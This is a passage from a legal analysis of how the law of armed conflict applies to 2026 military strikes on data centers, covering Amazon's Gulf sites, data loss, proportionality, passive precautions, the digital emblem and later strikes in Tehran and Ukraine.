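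Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. It also said that most customers in both regions had already resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon has not published how much data was lost or how many customers lost it. The kind of data is also unknown, and could range from abandoned test files to a clinic's only patient records. Bahrain's government had moved most of its systems to the cloud, so the loss may include public records, but there is no confirmed example.

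Some customers may have kept all their data in one country because data residency rules require certain data to stay within national borders. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the choice between risking the loss of data in a missile strike and risking heavy fines for backing it up in a city such as London or Frankfurt.

### Which harms count

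The proportionality rule covers civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects. An attacker must add these together and may not attack if the total would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule does not cover lost business or frustration. The table applies the rule to harms of the kind seen or feared in the Gulf, assuming that the building was a military objective.

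| Harm | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire damage to a civilian building next door | Yes | It is damage to a civilian object |
| Destruction of civilian customers' servers inside the target | Disputed | The United States and Israel treat the whole building as the target |
| A banking app that fails for a day | No | It is an inconvenience |
| Undamaged machines that nobody can use for months | Disputed | Lawyers disagree about loss of function |
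| Files lost for good | Disputed | Lawyers disagree about whether data is an object |
| A patient's death because a hospital lost its records | Yes, if foreseeable | It is a civilian death, though an indirect one |

Water damage that firefighting causes to a nearby civilian object counts the same as fire damage, because an attacker can foresee that firefighters will respond to a burning building.

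In Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt use banking in Dubai as their example of inconvenience. They write that an attacker need not consider customers' trouble in reaching their banking data unless it eventually leads to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. The likely length of the outage therefore matters. An office worker with a credit card can manage for a week without a banking app, but a laborer whose wages are available only through a phone may be unable to buy food long before then. Still, a planner who expected the banks to recover within a day or two, or to pay out cash at their branches, would have had little reason to foresee hunger.

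Loss of function is harder to classify. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for UNIDIR, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) found that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, and that 32 of them discussed the law of armed conflict. States with a restrictive view count a cyber operation as an attack only if it causes physical harm, while those with an expansive view also count operations that stop a system from working.

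That disagreement is mainly about hacking, and a strike by a drone with an explosive warhead is an attack on either view. But lawyers still have to decide whether a machine that the strike leaves intact but useless has suffered "damage". Servers in the third UAE zone that failed because they depended on the other two would be an example. The expansive view is more convincing for long interruptions, since an owner who can't use a server for six months is in much the same position as one whose server has burned. It is less convincing for an outage of a few hours, which is hard to distinguish from inconvenience.

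The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper addressed to states, says that attackers must assess "all reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects". Its example is harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. The wording does not specify whether the failure of the service itself counts as harm, or only the resulting illness and injury. The ICRC also asks states to discuss further what limits the law places on cyber operations that cause no physical damage, which suggests that it does not consider the question settled.

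### From failed storage to an injured patient

Suppose that a hospital keeps its patient records only in a data center that an enemy army also uses. A strike could harm a patient through these steps:

1. A drone sets the building on fire and destroys the servers.
2. The storage service fails, so the hospital's software cannot open any records.
3. Doctors have to work without lists of allergies, prescriptions and planned operations.
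4. A doctor gives a patient a drug to which she is allergic, and she dies.

Lawyers disagree about whether to count the burned servers, because the servers were inside the target. They also disagree about the failed software, because it is a loss of function. Slower work on the wards does not count by itself. The patient's death counts on every view, including the American and Israeli one, if the attacker could have foreseen it. Klonowska and Schmitt give the loss of critical medical services that affect health as an example of indirect harm that an attacker must consider.

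The attacker has to estimate this harm before anyone is hurt. Suppose 20 hospitals use the data center, together they treat 2,000 patients a day who depend on its records, and one in 1,000 of these patients would be seriously injured if the records were unavailable. That makes two serious injuries a day, or ten if the outage lasts five days. If half the patients are at hospitals with a usable copy elsewhere, the five-day total falls to five.

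Counting harm this way helps satisfy the requirement that it be "expected", which seems to mean more than a risk. In this example, any particular patient is very unlikely to be harmed, but some injuries are likely among the 10,000 patients treated over five days. A planner who considered each hospital separately might dismiss the danger at every one and overlook the total expected harm.

Outsiders seldom know which services a particular data center runs, but attackers can learn a lot from public sources. Bahrain's government had announced that health was among the areas it was moving to the cloud. Moffet and Travers recall that a 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data center of the French company OVHcloud took 3.6 million web pages offline. The fire made outages and lost files easy to foresee, but it is a weaker guide to injuries, which depend on whether hospitals have other copies of their data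 or can work from paper.

Medical data may also have its own protection. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a legal analysis of cyber operations against data, refers to scholarship on protecting the data of medical and humanitarian organizations whether or not data counts as an object. This protection is most useful against an attacker who means to delete patient records. It is less clear what it adds when an attack aimed at an army's servers also destroys a hospital's files.

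### Whether data is an object

If a set of data is a civilian object, its destruction counts as damage whether or not it leads to physical harm, such as an injured patient. Otherwise, only the broken disk and any physical harm that follows count.

Most of the experts who wrote the first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, concluded that data is not an object. They relied on the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible", and on what they called the ordinary meaning of the word. On their view, an operation against data falls outside the targeting rules unless it affects a system so badly that someone has to replace physical parts. A minority objected that this would let an army delete valuable civilian records without violating those rules. The majority replied that the minority was describing the law as it ought to be.

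Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, defends the minority's conclusion. He points out that the experts discussed only the ordinary meaning of "object" and never explained what it was. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which they cited, also requires an interpreter to consider a term's context and the treaty's purpose. Mačák argues that people can alter and destroy data, that "object" should have its present-day meaning, and that the Protocol exists to protect civilians. His interpretation would cover the contents of files as well as the code that makes machines work, while the legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss limits her analysis to the code.

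CCDCOE notes that "object" in the law of armed conflict includes locations and animals, so its legal meaning is already broader than its everyday one. This weakens the argument from ordinary meaning but does not fully answer the point about tangibility, since locations and animals are both tangible.

Mačák's interpretation would also make some data easier to attack lawfully. An army's weapons logs or supply records could be military objectives, while stock exchange and tax records would normally be civilian objects. CCDCOE gives the hypothetical example of an attack on a national registry of voting, tax and social benefit records. Deleting the registry is unlawful if data is an object. Otherwise, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not apply, and the main remaining protection is a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

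States are divided. According to CCDCOE, Denmark, Chile and Israel support the Tallinn majority's view, while Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data. The ICRC does not go quite as far, concentrating its argument on "essential civilian data". It finds the idea that an army may freely delete such data hard to reconcile with the law's purpose, and has urged states to agree that civilian data is protected. Schmitt's *Wired warfare 3.0* (2019) treats the question as one of two unresolved debates that will determine how well the law protects civilians in cyber operations.

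Mačák has the better argument about the purpose of the rules, but it is harder to show that his interpretation binds Iran. He responds to the lack of state practice by arguing that a sharp line between existing and desirable law does not suit international law, and that lawyers can interpret the treaty's words without first proving state practice. The customary rule that binds Iran uses the same words as the treaty, so his reasoning could apply to it too. But custom depends on what states do and accept, and seven states split between two opposing sides are not enough to establish a customary rule about data.

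### What the permanent loss changes

The dispute over whether data is an object has mostly concerned hackers who erase files but leave the machines working. In the Gulf, drones damaged the machines, and the files on them were lost. CCDCOE also considers cases where data loss is a foreseeable side effect of an attack on something else. It concludes that the status of data then does not affect whether the target was lawful. If data is an object, however, the attacker must count its loss as incidental damage under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

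Whether data counts as an object can greatly change how much civilian harm an attacker must weigh. Suppose a server worth $10,000 holds the only records of a clinic with 30,000 patients. If data is not an object, the attacker counts at most the $10,000 machine and any injuries that losing the records could foreseeably cause. If data is an object, the attacker must also count the records themselves, which might be irreplaceable and worth far more than the machine. The table shows how three kinds of loss would be counted.

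| Data lost in the strike | Data is not an object | All civilian data is an object | Essential civilian data has protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's only patient records | Only foreseeable physical consequences count | The loss counts heavily | The loss counts heavily |
| A shop's only archive of old advertisements | The loss does not count | The loss counts, but for little | The loss probably does not count |
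| Tax records with an up-to-date copy abroad | The loss does not count | The loss counts for very little | The loss counts for very little |

Amazon's September notices therefore matter most to lawyers who regard data as an object. Until then, customers who couldn't reach their files might still have hoped to recover them, and the harm looked like a long loss of function. The notices showed that some of the data was permanently lost. This changed little for lawyers who agree with the Tallinn majority, unless the missing files led to injury or to damage elsewhere. Even on the broadest view, nobody can say how heavily the loss should count without knowing what was in the files.

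Treating data as an object could also affect the dispute about civilian servers inside a military objective. Lawyers who combined Mačák's interpretation with Alcala and Nasu's separate treatment of data, servers and building could count a bank's lost files as civilian harm even where they did not count the burned servers. Israel would reject this conclusion because it does not accept that data is an object.

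### Objects indispensable to survival

Moffet and Travers argue that strikes on data centers may also violate the ban on attacking or rendering useless "objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population". They accept that the phrase traditionally meant things like food, livestock and water, but say that software now manages many of these, and that data centers run programs for water supply, desalination, electricity and transport.

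A court could read the words "render useless" to cover a strike on a data center that foreseeably stopped a desalination plant, and so treat the strike as an attack on the water supply. If the plant can't run without its control software, losing that software leaves it as useless to the people who drink its water as bombing it would. The argument is much weaker if operators can run the plant by hand or if a computer at the plant can take over.

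A further difficulty is that Article 54 of the Protocol applies only when the attacker specifically intends to deny civilians or the enemy the sustenance that the object provides. Iran said that it struck Amazon because of the company's military and intelligence role, and nothing suggests that it wanted to cut off water or food. The ICRC's version of the customary rule does not mention this purpose, which helps Moffet and Travers because, of the two, only the customary rule binds Iran. But they do not show that the damaged Amazon buildings ran any water or power system. They mention that Dubai uses AI in its public services and has 23 data centers, so that software could have been running in many other places.

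The claim is therefore plausible for some data centers but unproven for Amazon's. If a strike on a military objective interrupted a city's water supply, the proportionality rule would still require the attacker to count the foreseeable illness and deaths.

### How backups affect both sides of the balance

Copies of data in other places reduce the harm to civilians, because a bank that can restart in another region loses a few hours of service instead of its records. Copies of the army's data also reduce the attacker's gain, so the balance between harm and gain depends on whose data has been copied.

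| | Civilian customers have copies elsewhere | Civilian customers have no other copies |
|---|---|---|
| **The army has copies elsewhere** | Little advantage and little lasting harm | Little advantage and severe harm: the attack is probably disproportionate |
| **The army has no other copy** | Large advantage and little lasting harm: the attack is easiest to justify | Large advantage and severe harm: the hardest case |

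An army has strong reasons to back up anything it needs in battle and can usually pay to do so. A small clinic may not be able to afford backups in a second cloud region, and data residency rules may prevent it from using one. Backups may therefore protect the army more reliably than civilian customers in the same building, which would make a strike on that building harder to justify. Amazon's statement that most customers had resumed work elsewhere weakens this argument, but it does not cover those who had not.

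The expected loss of data also depended on the order of the strikes. An attacker planning to hit one building in the UAE could have expected most data in Amazon's main storage service to survive, but not files that customers kept only in that building. A strike on a second zone threatened far more data. If Iran planned both UAE strikes as a single operation and wanted to claim their combined military advantage, it would also have had to count their combined civilian harm.

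Only harm expected before an attack counts in judging proportionality, so Amazon's announcement in September cannot by itself show that a strike in March was disproportionate. The apparent absence of deaths does not show that Iran complied with the rule either. An attacker who expects dozens of patients to die for a trivial military gain violates the rule even if doctors save them all.

Iranian planners' expectations are not public. On 1 March they could have foreseen that a fire would destroy servers, interrupt services and erase some files that had no copies. They would have found it harder to predict that Amazon would give up on all the data held only in Bahrain, especially since the first drone there did not hit the building directly.

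By the April strike in Bahrain, Amazon had spent about a month urging customers to back up their data and consider moving it, so a planner could reasonably expect less of it to remain there. But the region had already lost one zone, which left customers who could not move their data abroad with less protection. An attacker who knew this would have had to expect that damage to a second zone could take the whole region offline and destroy some customers' last copies.

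## Duties of militaries, host states and cloud companies before an attack

How much a strike on a data center harms civilians depends partly on decisions made years earlier, such as where an army keeps its data and which other customers share the building. The law of armed conflict regulates some of these decisions through the duty to take passive precautions, which requires the side that may be attacked to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. In the Gulf, this duty could apply to the American armed forces and to the governments of the UAE and Bahrain, but it does not bind Amazon directly.

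### What the rule requires

The rule appears in Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* quotes. "To the maximum extent feasible", a party to a conflict must:

- try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives
- avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas
- take other necessary precautions to protect the civilians and civilian objects under its control.

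In a war with Iran, the customary version of the duty to take precautions applies. Rule 22 of the ICRC's study requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control. According to Just Security, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* interprets this for digital systems as a duty to separate, compartmentalize or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

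What is feasible depends partly on "the success of military operations", so an army does not have to give up a capability it badly needs just because a safer arrangement exists. It has a much weaker excuse for rejecting the safer arrangement if the only drawback is a slightly higher cost.

The duty to avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas is poorly suited to data centers. It protects people who live near a target, such as an ammunition depot, but the people who depend on a data center may live far away. Moffet and Travers point out that most data centers stand in less populated industrial zones because they need so much space, power and water. An army could comply with the duty and still put its targeting software in a remote data center that holds the records of every hospital in the country. The general duty to take other necessary precautions therefore matters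 more for data centers.

It is also unclear when the duty begins. Article 58 applies to parties to a conflict, which suggests that the duty starts with the war. That would have left hardly any time in the Gulf, where the first drone hit Amazon the day after the war began. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, Zhou (2026), a legal adviser at the ICRC, includes separation among the preparations to make in peacetime. Zhou also wants states to clarify in advance when military use may turn civilian infrastructure into a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, likewise hold that peacetime decisions about the location and protection of data centers may determine the risks to civilians once a war starts. Even if the law imposes no duty before the war, most of the useful measures will no longer be feasible for a state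 that waits until then.

### When the defender fails

Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians, so an attacker must take precautions even if the defender has not. Quéguiner argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that both sides must take precautions to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm.

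An army violates its duty to take passive precautions if it runs targeting software in a data center that serves hospitals while suitable servers sit idle in a bunker. An attacker must still verify that the software is in the building, count the foreseeable harm to patients, and look for a less harmful way to stop the software.

In most cases, an army that shares a cloud with hospitals and schools is not using civilians as human shields, though Moffet and Travers ask whether it risks using them as "a digital shield". The ban on human shields concerns using people's presence to protect a military objective, and an army that rents a server for its fast chips is not trying to gain protection from the other customers. The difference matters for criminal law because the Rome Statute makes the use of human shields a war crime but does not list a failure to take passive precautions.

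If no armed force was using Amazon's two UAE buildings, they held no military workloads to move elsewhere, and better separation would not have strengthened their civilian status. Just Security found too little public information to assess whether American or other forces had met their duty.

### Keeping military work off commercial sites

Armed forces achieve the most complete separation by staying out of data centers that serve civilians, including civilian government agencies. South Korea has done this for some of its military work by building a Defense Integrated Data Center for sensitive documents and operational plans. Just Security reports that North Korean hacking attacks on the center in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. The case is good evidence that separate systems can contain a break-in, but weaker evidence that they would protect civilians from bombs, which could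 also damage neighboring buildings.

A data center run by the military has disadvantages for the army. The enemy knows what it is for and may treat it as a military objective for as long as it keeps that function. The army has to defend it and keep a second site in case the first fails. It also has to buy enough computers for its busiest days, even if many of them stand idle the rest of the year, whereas a cloud company can rent its spare machines to other customers.

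Israel's more basic objection is that large technology companies provide advanced AI chips and storage that it could not obtain through state-owned data centers alone. UNIDIR partly supports this, writing that only commercial cloud providers can currently manage computing on the scale that modern military operations need. If that is right, forbidding an army to use commercial technology could deprive it of important capabilities, and the army could lawfully keep using that technology because it is required to take only feasible precautions.

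But the objection is about who supplies the technology, and an army can buy a company's chips and software without sharing a building with banks. Amazon and Microsoft already reserve cloud regions for the Pentagon. The objection is stronger for a smaller state, which may be unable to afford a reserved region, than for the United States. It is also stronger for work that needs thousands of scarce chips than for document storage, which ordinary military servers can handle.

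### Separate buildings and modular units

A military that needs a commercial provider can ask for a building of its own. Just Security's best example is the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon, which run separately from civilian data and services. Klonowska and Schmitt did not know whether Amazon's Gulf sites had any of these modules.

Housing military computers in a separate module protects a civilian data center better if the two are also far apart. If an army puts a module in the parking lot of a bank's data center, the two are separate objects and the bank's building stays civilian, but a drone that hits the module could still set fire to the data center. If both draw power from the same generators, an attacker might also have a reason to strike the generators. A module on a remote base avoids these problems, but it holds far fewer machines than a cloud region and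 needs its own power, cooling and staff.

Cloud companies often rely on separation by software instead. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that access controls and virtual separation can keep military data apart from civilian data while both still depend on the same physical equipment. This may help contain a hacking operation, but it cannot stop a fire. It also allows an enemy to argue that the shared equipment contributes to military action. The ICRC recommends separating military and civilian infrastructure "physically or technically" to the extent feasible, but only physical separation protects against drones.

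Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, doubt that many technology companies can currently separate military from civilian use. They write that when a government buys a standard commercial product, the company may be able to tell the two apart only at the level of the individual user. This is a real difficulty for email or office software sold to a whole government, but their argument is less convincing for classified work, because the Pentagon already requires dedicated hardware for data classified up to Secret.

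### Keeping military work away from hospitals and banks

A military that has to share a data center with civilian customers can still choose one that holds less sensitive data. Just Security suggests running military data and AI only in centers that do not support critical civilian data, such as health and banking records. A strike would then spare clinics' records, though it would still destroy the files of other businesses, such as shops and game companies.

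This is the cheapest option, and it protects civilians least. It moves the risk to other customers, who may not know that they share a data center with a military. The provider must also know which customers are critical, but it may not know what its customers run. A small software firm could look unimportant even though several hospitals use its program to schedule operations.

The arrangement can also conflict with the way a cloud protects data, which is to keep copies in separate buildings. In a region with three buildings, A, B and C, hospitals might keep copies of their records in all three. If the provider confines the army to A and moves the hospitals to B and C, the hospitals have two copies instead of three, and the army has no second copy in the region. If the army also takes over B, every hospital depends on C alone. A larger region would have enough buildings for both, but in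 a small one either the army or the hospitals must accept a greater risk of losing data or pay to keep a copy elsewhere.

Moving the files is not enough to protect the hospitals if their systems still depend on the army's building, as some services in Amazon's third UAE zone depended on the two damaged zones. The provider would also have to make sure that B and C could work without A.

### When one state's army uses another state's building

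Article 58 and the customary rule mostly protect civilians and civilian objects under a party's "control". That term is hard to apply when an American unit rents machines in Dubai, because the United States controls where its unit runs software but the UAE governs the people who depend on the building. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to take extra measures would fall on the state that hosts a data center, the state that benefits from it or the company that runs it.

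The answer that best fits the law is to give each state the part it can control.

| Actor | What it can decide | Duty under the law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign army renting machines | Where it runs its workloads | Bound as a party to the conflict, although local civilians may not be under its control |
| Host state that is at war | Building permits, data laws and terms for foreign forces | Must take feasible precautions for its own population |
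| Host state that is neutral | The same | Not bound by Article 58, but the law of neutrality limits military use of its territory |
| Cloud company | Which customers share a building | No direct duty under Article 58; national law and contracts can impose one |

The foreign army's duty has the weakest basis in the text. The army must avoid placing a military objective near a densely populated area in any country, but an industrial zone that houses a data center may not count as such an area. Moffet and Travers also rely on the duty of constant care, which requires armed forces to try to spare civilians throughout military operations. That duty does not depend on control, so it could cover an army that chooses to run targeting software beside another country's hospital records.

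If Iran's bombardment put the UAE and Bahrain at war with Iran, they had to take feasible precautions to protect people on their territory. They could do so only if they knew about any foreign military workloads in data centers there. A host state could require foreign forces to disclose these workloads or forbid them from running any outside their bases.

The rule on passive precautions in Article 58 is harder to apply when the host state is neutral. UNIDIR warns that the computing behind a military operation may be spread across neutral countries, which could tempt an enemy to strike far from the fighting. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly kept intercepted calls in the Netherlands, which was not a party to the war in Gaza. The rule did little for Dutch civilians, because they were not under Israel's control and the Netherlands had no duty under Article 58 to protect them.

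### Proposals for separation and disclosure

Moffet and Travers make the strictest demand, that all states physically separate civilian data centers from those that armies use to find and strike targets. They compare shared data centers with munitions factories, which they say a state may not put in residential areas. The comparison overstates the existing rule, because Article 58 requires states to avoid such places only as far as feasible. As a proposal for new national rules, strict separation is clearer than a feasibility test that each army applies to itself.

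SMEX also wants government regulation and data center operators' policies to firmly separate military from civilian use. It believes that data centers should not be lawful targets and asks governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. That belief is too broad as a description of present law, because an army's own data center can plainly be a military objective. The request for precautions reflects the fact that a data center's civilian status depends on how people use it.

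UNIDIR wants states and companies to agree on their roles and on how to assess the risks, as large arms manufacturers may already do for their factories. Making this agreement in peacetime would prevent the army, the host state and the provider from each assuming that the others had dealt with the problem. UNIDIR is also working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, but these cannot force an army to leave a shared building.

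An earlier article in Just Security, published jointly with Tech Policy Press, recommends that companies be as open as possible with civilian customers about the harm they might face when an armed conflict involves the services they use. A hospital that knew an army was renting machines in the same data center could move its data or keep another copy elsewhere. The army would probably object, because telling hundreds of customers would effectively tell the enemy as well.

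Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies label military workloads with metadata, which is information attached to a program or file. A company could then see which buildings an army is using and route the army's work elsewhere to separate it from other workloads. An attacker outside the system could not read the labels, so they would not by themselves help anyone choose a lawful target. An enemy who broke into the system could use them to find the buildings that handle military work.

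The same lawyers advise companies to publicize that their sites are civilian and what harm an attack could cause. This could affect how the law applies, because an attacker who has read that a building supports 20 hospitals can hardly claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable. But the announcement has to be true, and a company that will not discuss its military customers would have difficulty making it. Publicity could also backfire if the enemy wants to cause economic damage, as the IRGC general who threatened every economic center in the region appeared to.

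A company could reduce the conflict with secrecy by promising to keep all military customers out of a particular region and letting an independent auditor check that it does. It would not have to name any customer. Neither Amazon nor the Gulf governments made such a promise in their statements about the strikes.

States have also discussed the subject through a global initiative on the law of armed conflict that began in September 2024. Zhou reports that Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a first draft on digital technology in April 2026. In November, the ICRC announced practical guidance from the wider initiative in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026), ahead of a conference in Jordan in December. Such guidance helps states apply existing law but does not create new obligations.

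### The digital emblem

A red cross on a hospital roof shows pilots that the law specially protects the building. The ICRC is developing a digital equivalent, a machine-readable marker that cryptography makes hard to forge. Hospitals and certain humanitarian organizations could attach it to their systems so that military hackers would recognize the systems as protected.

According to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, nearly 160 technology companies pledged to promote the project, and the International Committee of Military Medicine later endorsed it. Hickey and colleagues report that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, chartered a working group in July 2025, and that developers announced a prototype in July 2026.

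The digital emblem would have done little for Amazon's buildings. It makes existing protection visible but gives none to banks, shops or a cloud company as such. A Shahed drone flying to fixed coordinates does not scan for digital markers. If a hospital marked its files, the marker would identify only the hospital's system, and an army could still be using other machines in the same hall. Hickey and colleagues accept that the emblem may not solve the problem of shared infrastructure.

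The marker could help indirectly. If planners found it on systems that they knew were in a particular building, they would have to expect medical harm from a strike there. But tracing cloud systems to a building is difficult.

### When staff could lose protection

A data center's staff are civilians and lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's interpretation, which Hickey and colleagues summarize, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations, to kill or injure protected people, or to damage protected objects. It must cause that harm directly or be part of a coordinated operation that does. It must be designed to support one side against another.

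Routine maintenance does not meet these conditions, because any harm to the enemy depends on what an army later does with the servers. Breaking into an enemy's air defense network during an attack almost certainly meets them. Adjusting an AI model so that it can pick out targets for that night is a harder case, but the link to the harm may be direct if the adjustment is part of planning that particular attack. Making general improvements to a model that an army might use the next month looks more like ordinary war production, which is too remote from the harm.

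Hickey and colleagues expect a hostile state to argue for a broader view that includes people who write military hacking software or refine targeting models. They advise companies to teach employees what their work and public statements might suggest to an enemy. A boastful post about helping an army could lead an enemy to misjudge what the person does, although it does not remove anyone's legal protection.

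Technicians may face more danger if they move closer to the fighting. UNIDIR expects that armies could soon need company engineers at or near the front to keep their systems running. Even an engineer who legally remained a civilian could die in a lawful attack on the equipment.

### Compensation from the host states

Amazon is unlikely to win compensation from Bahrain or the UAE for Iran's strikes under an investment treaty. These treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a host state before an international tribunal. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* examines the treaty between the United States and Bahrain, which came into force in 2001.

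Under Article 4 of that treaty, which covers war losses, Bahrain must pay if its own forces or authorities requisition an American investment, or destroy one when the situation did not require it. Iran caused the damage to Amazon, so neither case applies. For other war losses, Bahrain only has to treat American investors as well as it treats its own companies and those of third countries. If it compensated a Bahraini data center company for similar losses but refused Amazon, Amazon could bring a claim for discrimination.

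The United States and the UAE have no investment treaty. Their 2004 agreement on trade and investment relations does not protect investors as such a treaty would, so Amazon has no claim under it. If an Amazon subsidiary in a third country owns the buildings, it might have rights under that country's treaty with the UAE.

Many investment treaties also promise "full protection and security", which Hickey and colleagues describe as a duty to take due care to protect an investment from harm. To use such a clause, Amazon would have to show that the host state failed to take reasonable measures. This would be hard to prove against a government that was trying to shoot down hundreds of drones and missiles across its whole territory. A national security exception could also limit the claim.

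A contract might serve Amazon better. Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies ask public-sector customers to cover losses from their own use of a service, but add that such cover is usually available only in narrow circumstances, such as when an agency has designated the risk as "unusually hazardous". An army that had to cover such losses would also have a financial reason to ask for a separate building.

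### What has changed in the Gulf

Since March, Amazon has responded mainly by moving customers away. In September, the company told them to transfer their data to other regions and gave no date for completing repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This protects customers who can move, but not those whose data must stay in the country by law. The Gulf governments could change this at little expense by letting hospitals and banks keep emergency copies abroad.

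Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers. Enough rock or concrete would stop a small drone, though not necessarily a heavy missile, and the data center would still need power lines and cooling equipment above ground. UNIDIR notes that data centers are often as large as small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect. Putting one underground would not change its legal status. If an army shared it with banks, the banks' systems would still be in the same building as a possible military objective.

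*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers over a wider area and treating them as critical infrastructure, with defenses that go beyond cybersecurity. Spreading them out would make it harder for two drones to disable most of a cloud region, as happened in the UAE. But it would protect civilians less if an army copied its files to every new site.

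Investors have reacted unevenly. Pure DC, a British data center operator, paused all its investments in the region after damage to one of its UAE sites, according to SMEX. By September, more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease for its planned share of a five-gigawatt complex in the UAE, though the delay may have causes other than the strikes. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* finds that large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman are still attracting investment. Those projects are at the stage when separate military buildings would be easiest to plan.

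## How other attacks on data centers were justified in 2026

Amazon's data centers were the first of several that armed forces hit in 2026. Reports attribute strikes on data centers in Tehran to American or Israeli forces, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's data centers. These attacks and the reasons states gave for them are relevant to the Amazon strikes because they are evidence of the customary law that binds Iran.

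### Tehran

On 5 March, two days after Amazon attributed its damage to drones, US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers. Moffet and Travers call the strikes a response to the attacks on Amazon but quote no explanation from either government. They wrote within weeks of the strikes, so an explanation may have followed.

Little is known about who used the buildings. Tehran has 15 data centers, and Moffet and Travers could not tell which the bombs had damaged. SMEX cites civil society reports that one had links to the IRGC. If the IRGC ran its command network there, the building was a military objective on any reading of the law. But the IRGC also controls large commercial businesses, and a site where one of them hosts shopping websites would be civilian.

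Another strike attributed to American or Israeli forces hit a data center of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, on 11 March. The bank has long-standing ties to the armed forces and has absorbed several banks that the military and police owned. In 2007 the US Treasury sanctioned it for financing Iran's missile program. An attacker could therefore argue that its computers processed payments to soldiers or missile suppliers. Lawyers disagree about whether paying soldiers contributes directly enough to military action to make the data center a lawful target, but the argument is stronger for payments for missile parts. In either case, the attacker would have to show that losing this building would disrupt the payments. A bank with a current copy of its ledger elsewhere could resume paying the army within hours. If the copy failed, ordinary depositors would also lose access to their accounts.

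Moffet and Travers warn that strikes like those of 5 March risk being indiscriminate, but they had almost no facts about the two sites.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecom sites in mid-September. On 25 September a strike damaged a Datagroup data center in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike shut down a Cosmonova data center, also in a Kyiv office building, and interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the strikes also left some Kyiv residents without internet access.

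On 26 September, Russia's Defense Ministry said it was striking data centers because they "process and transmit intelligence ...". A day later it said that the Kyiv data centers of two companies, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, had provided Ukraine's forces with high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) carried a 6 October statement in which the ministry said that four more sites, Parkovy, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky, were used in the interests of the Ukrainian military.

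Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* (2026) reported that Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies by 8 October. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counted five sites for all of October. The two counts do not necessarily conflict, because Meduza's includes late September and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relied on the ministry's reports.

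Russia's explanation is of a kind the law recognizes, because a data center that handles an army's current intelligence makes an effective contribution to military action. The ministry also went further than Iran by naming a series of sites. Its claim is more plausible than Iran's was for the UAE, because Ukraine's army is fighting at home and has obvious reasons to use Ukrainian networks. But the ministry gave much the same reason for every site and, in these statements, did not identify a unit or system that any of them served. The statements therefore do not establish what was running in the Cosmonova building.

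The claim about internet access is weaker than the one about intelligence. A link that carries orders to artillery units is a good target, but soldiers also use the internet to call home. The ministry did not distinguish between these uses when it boasted of forcing Ukrainian personnel into a "digital detox", a phrase that usually means a break from phones and social media. Stopping soldiers from browsing is hardly a definite military advantage. Backups also weaken the claim, because after Datagroup had kept operating from other sites, Russian planners had reason to expect less advantage from hitting a similar provider.

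The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, instead thought Russia was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because Russia was doing badly on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). This inference about motive would not settle the legal question even if it were correct, because an attacker may welcome the economic damage from striking a military objective, as long as that damage is not the only gain.

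Because of their location, the Kyiv strikes are more dangerous to people than the UAE strikes appear to have been. An attacker who hits a data center in an office block has to take into account the workers on the other floors, at least during the day. On 28 September a drone set fire to a building of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, and the city's mayor reported one death and three injuries. A Ukrtelecom office and the German embassy are nearby. The intended target is unclear, as it is for the first incident in Bahrain.

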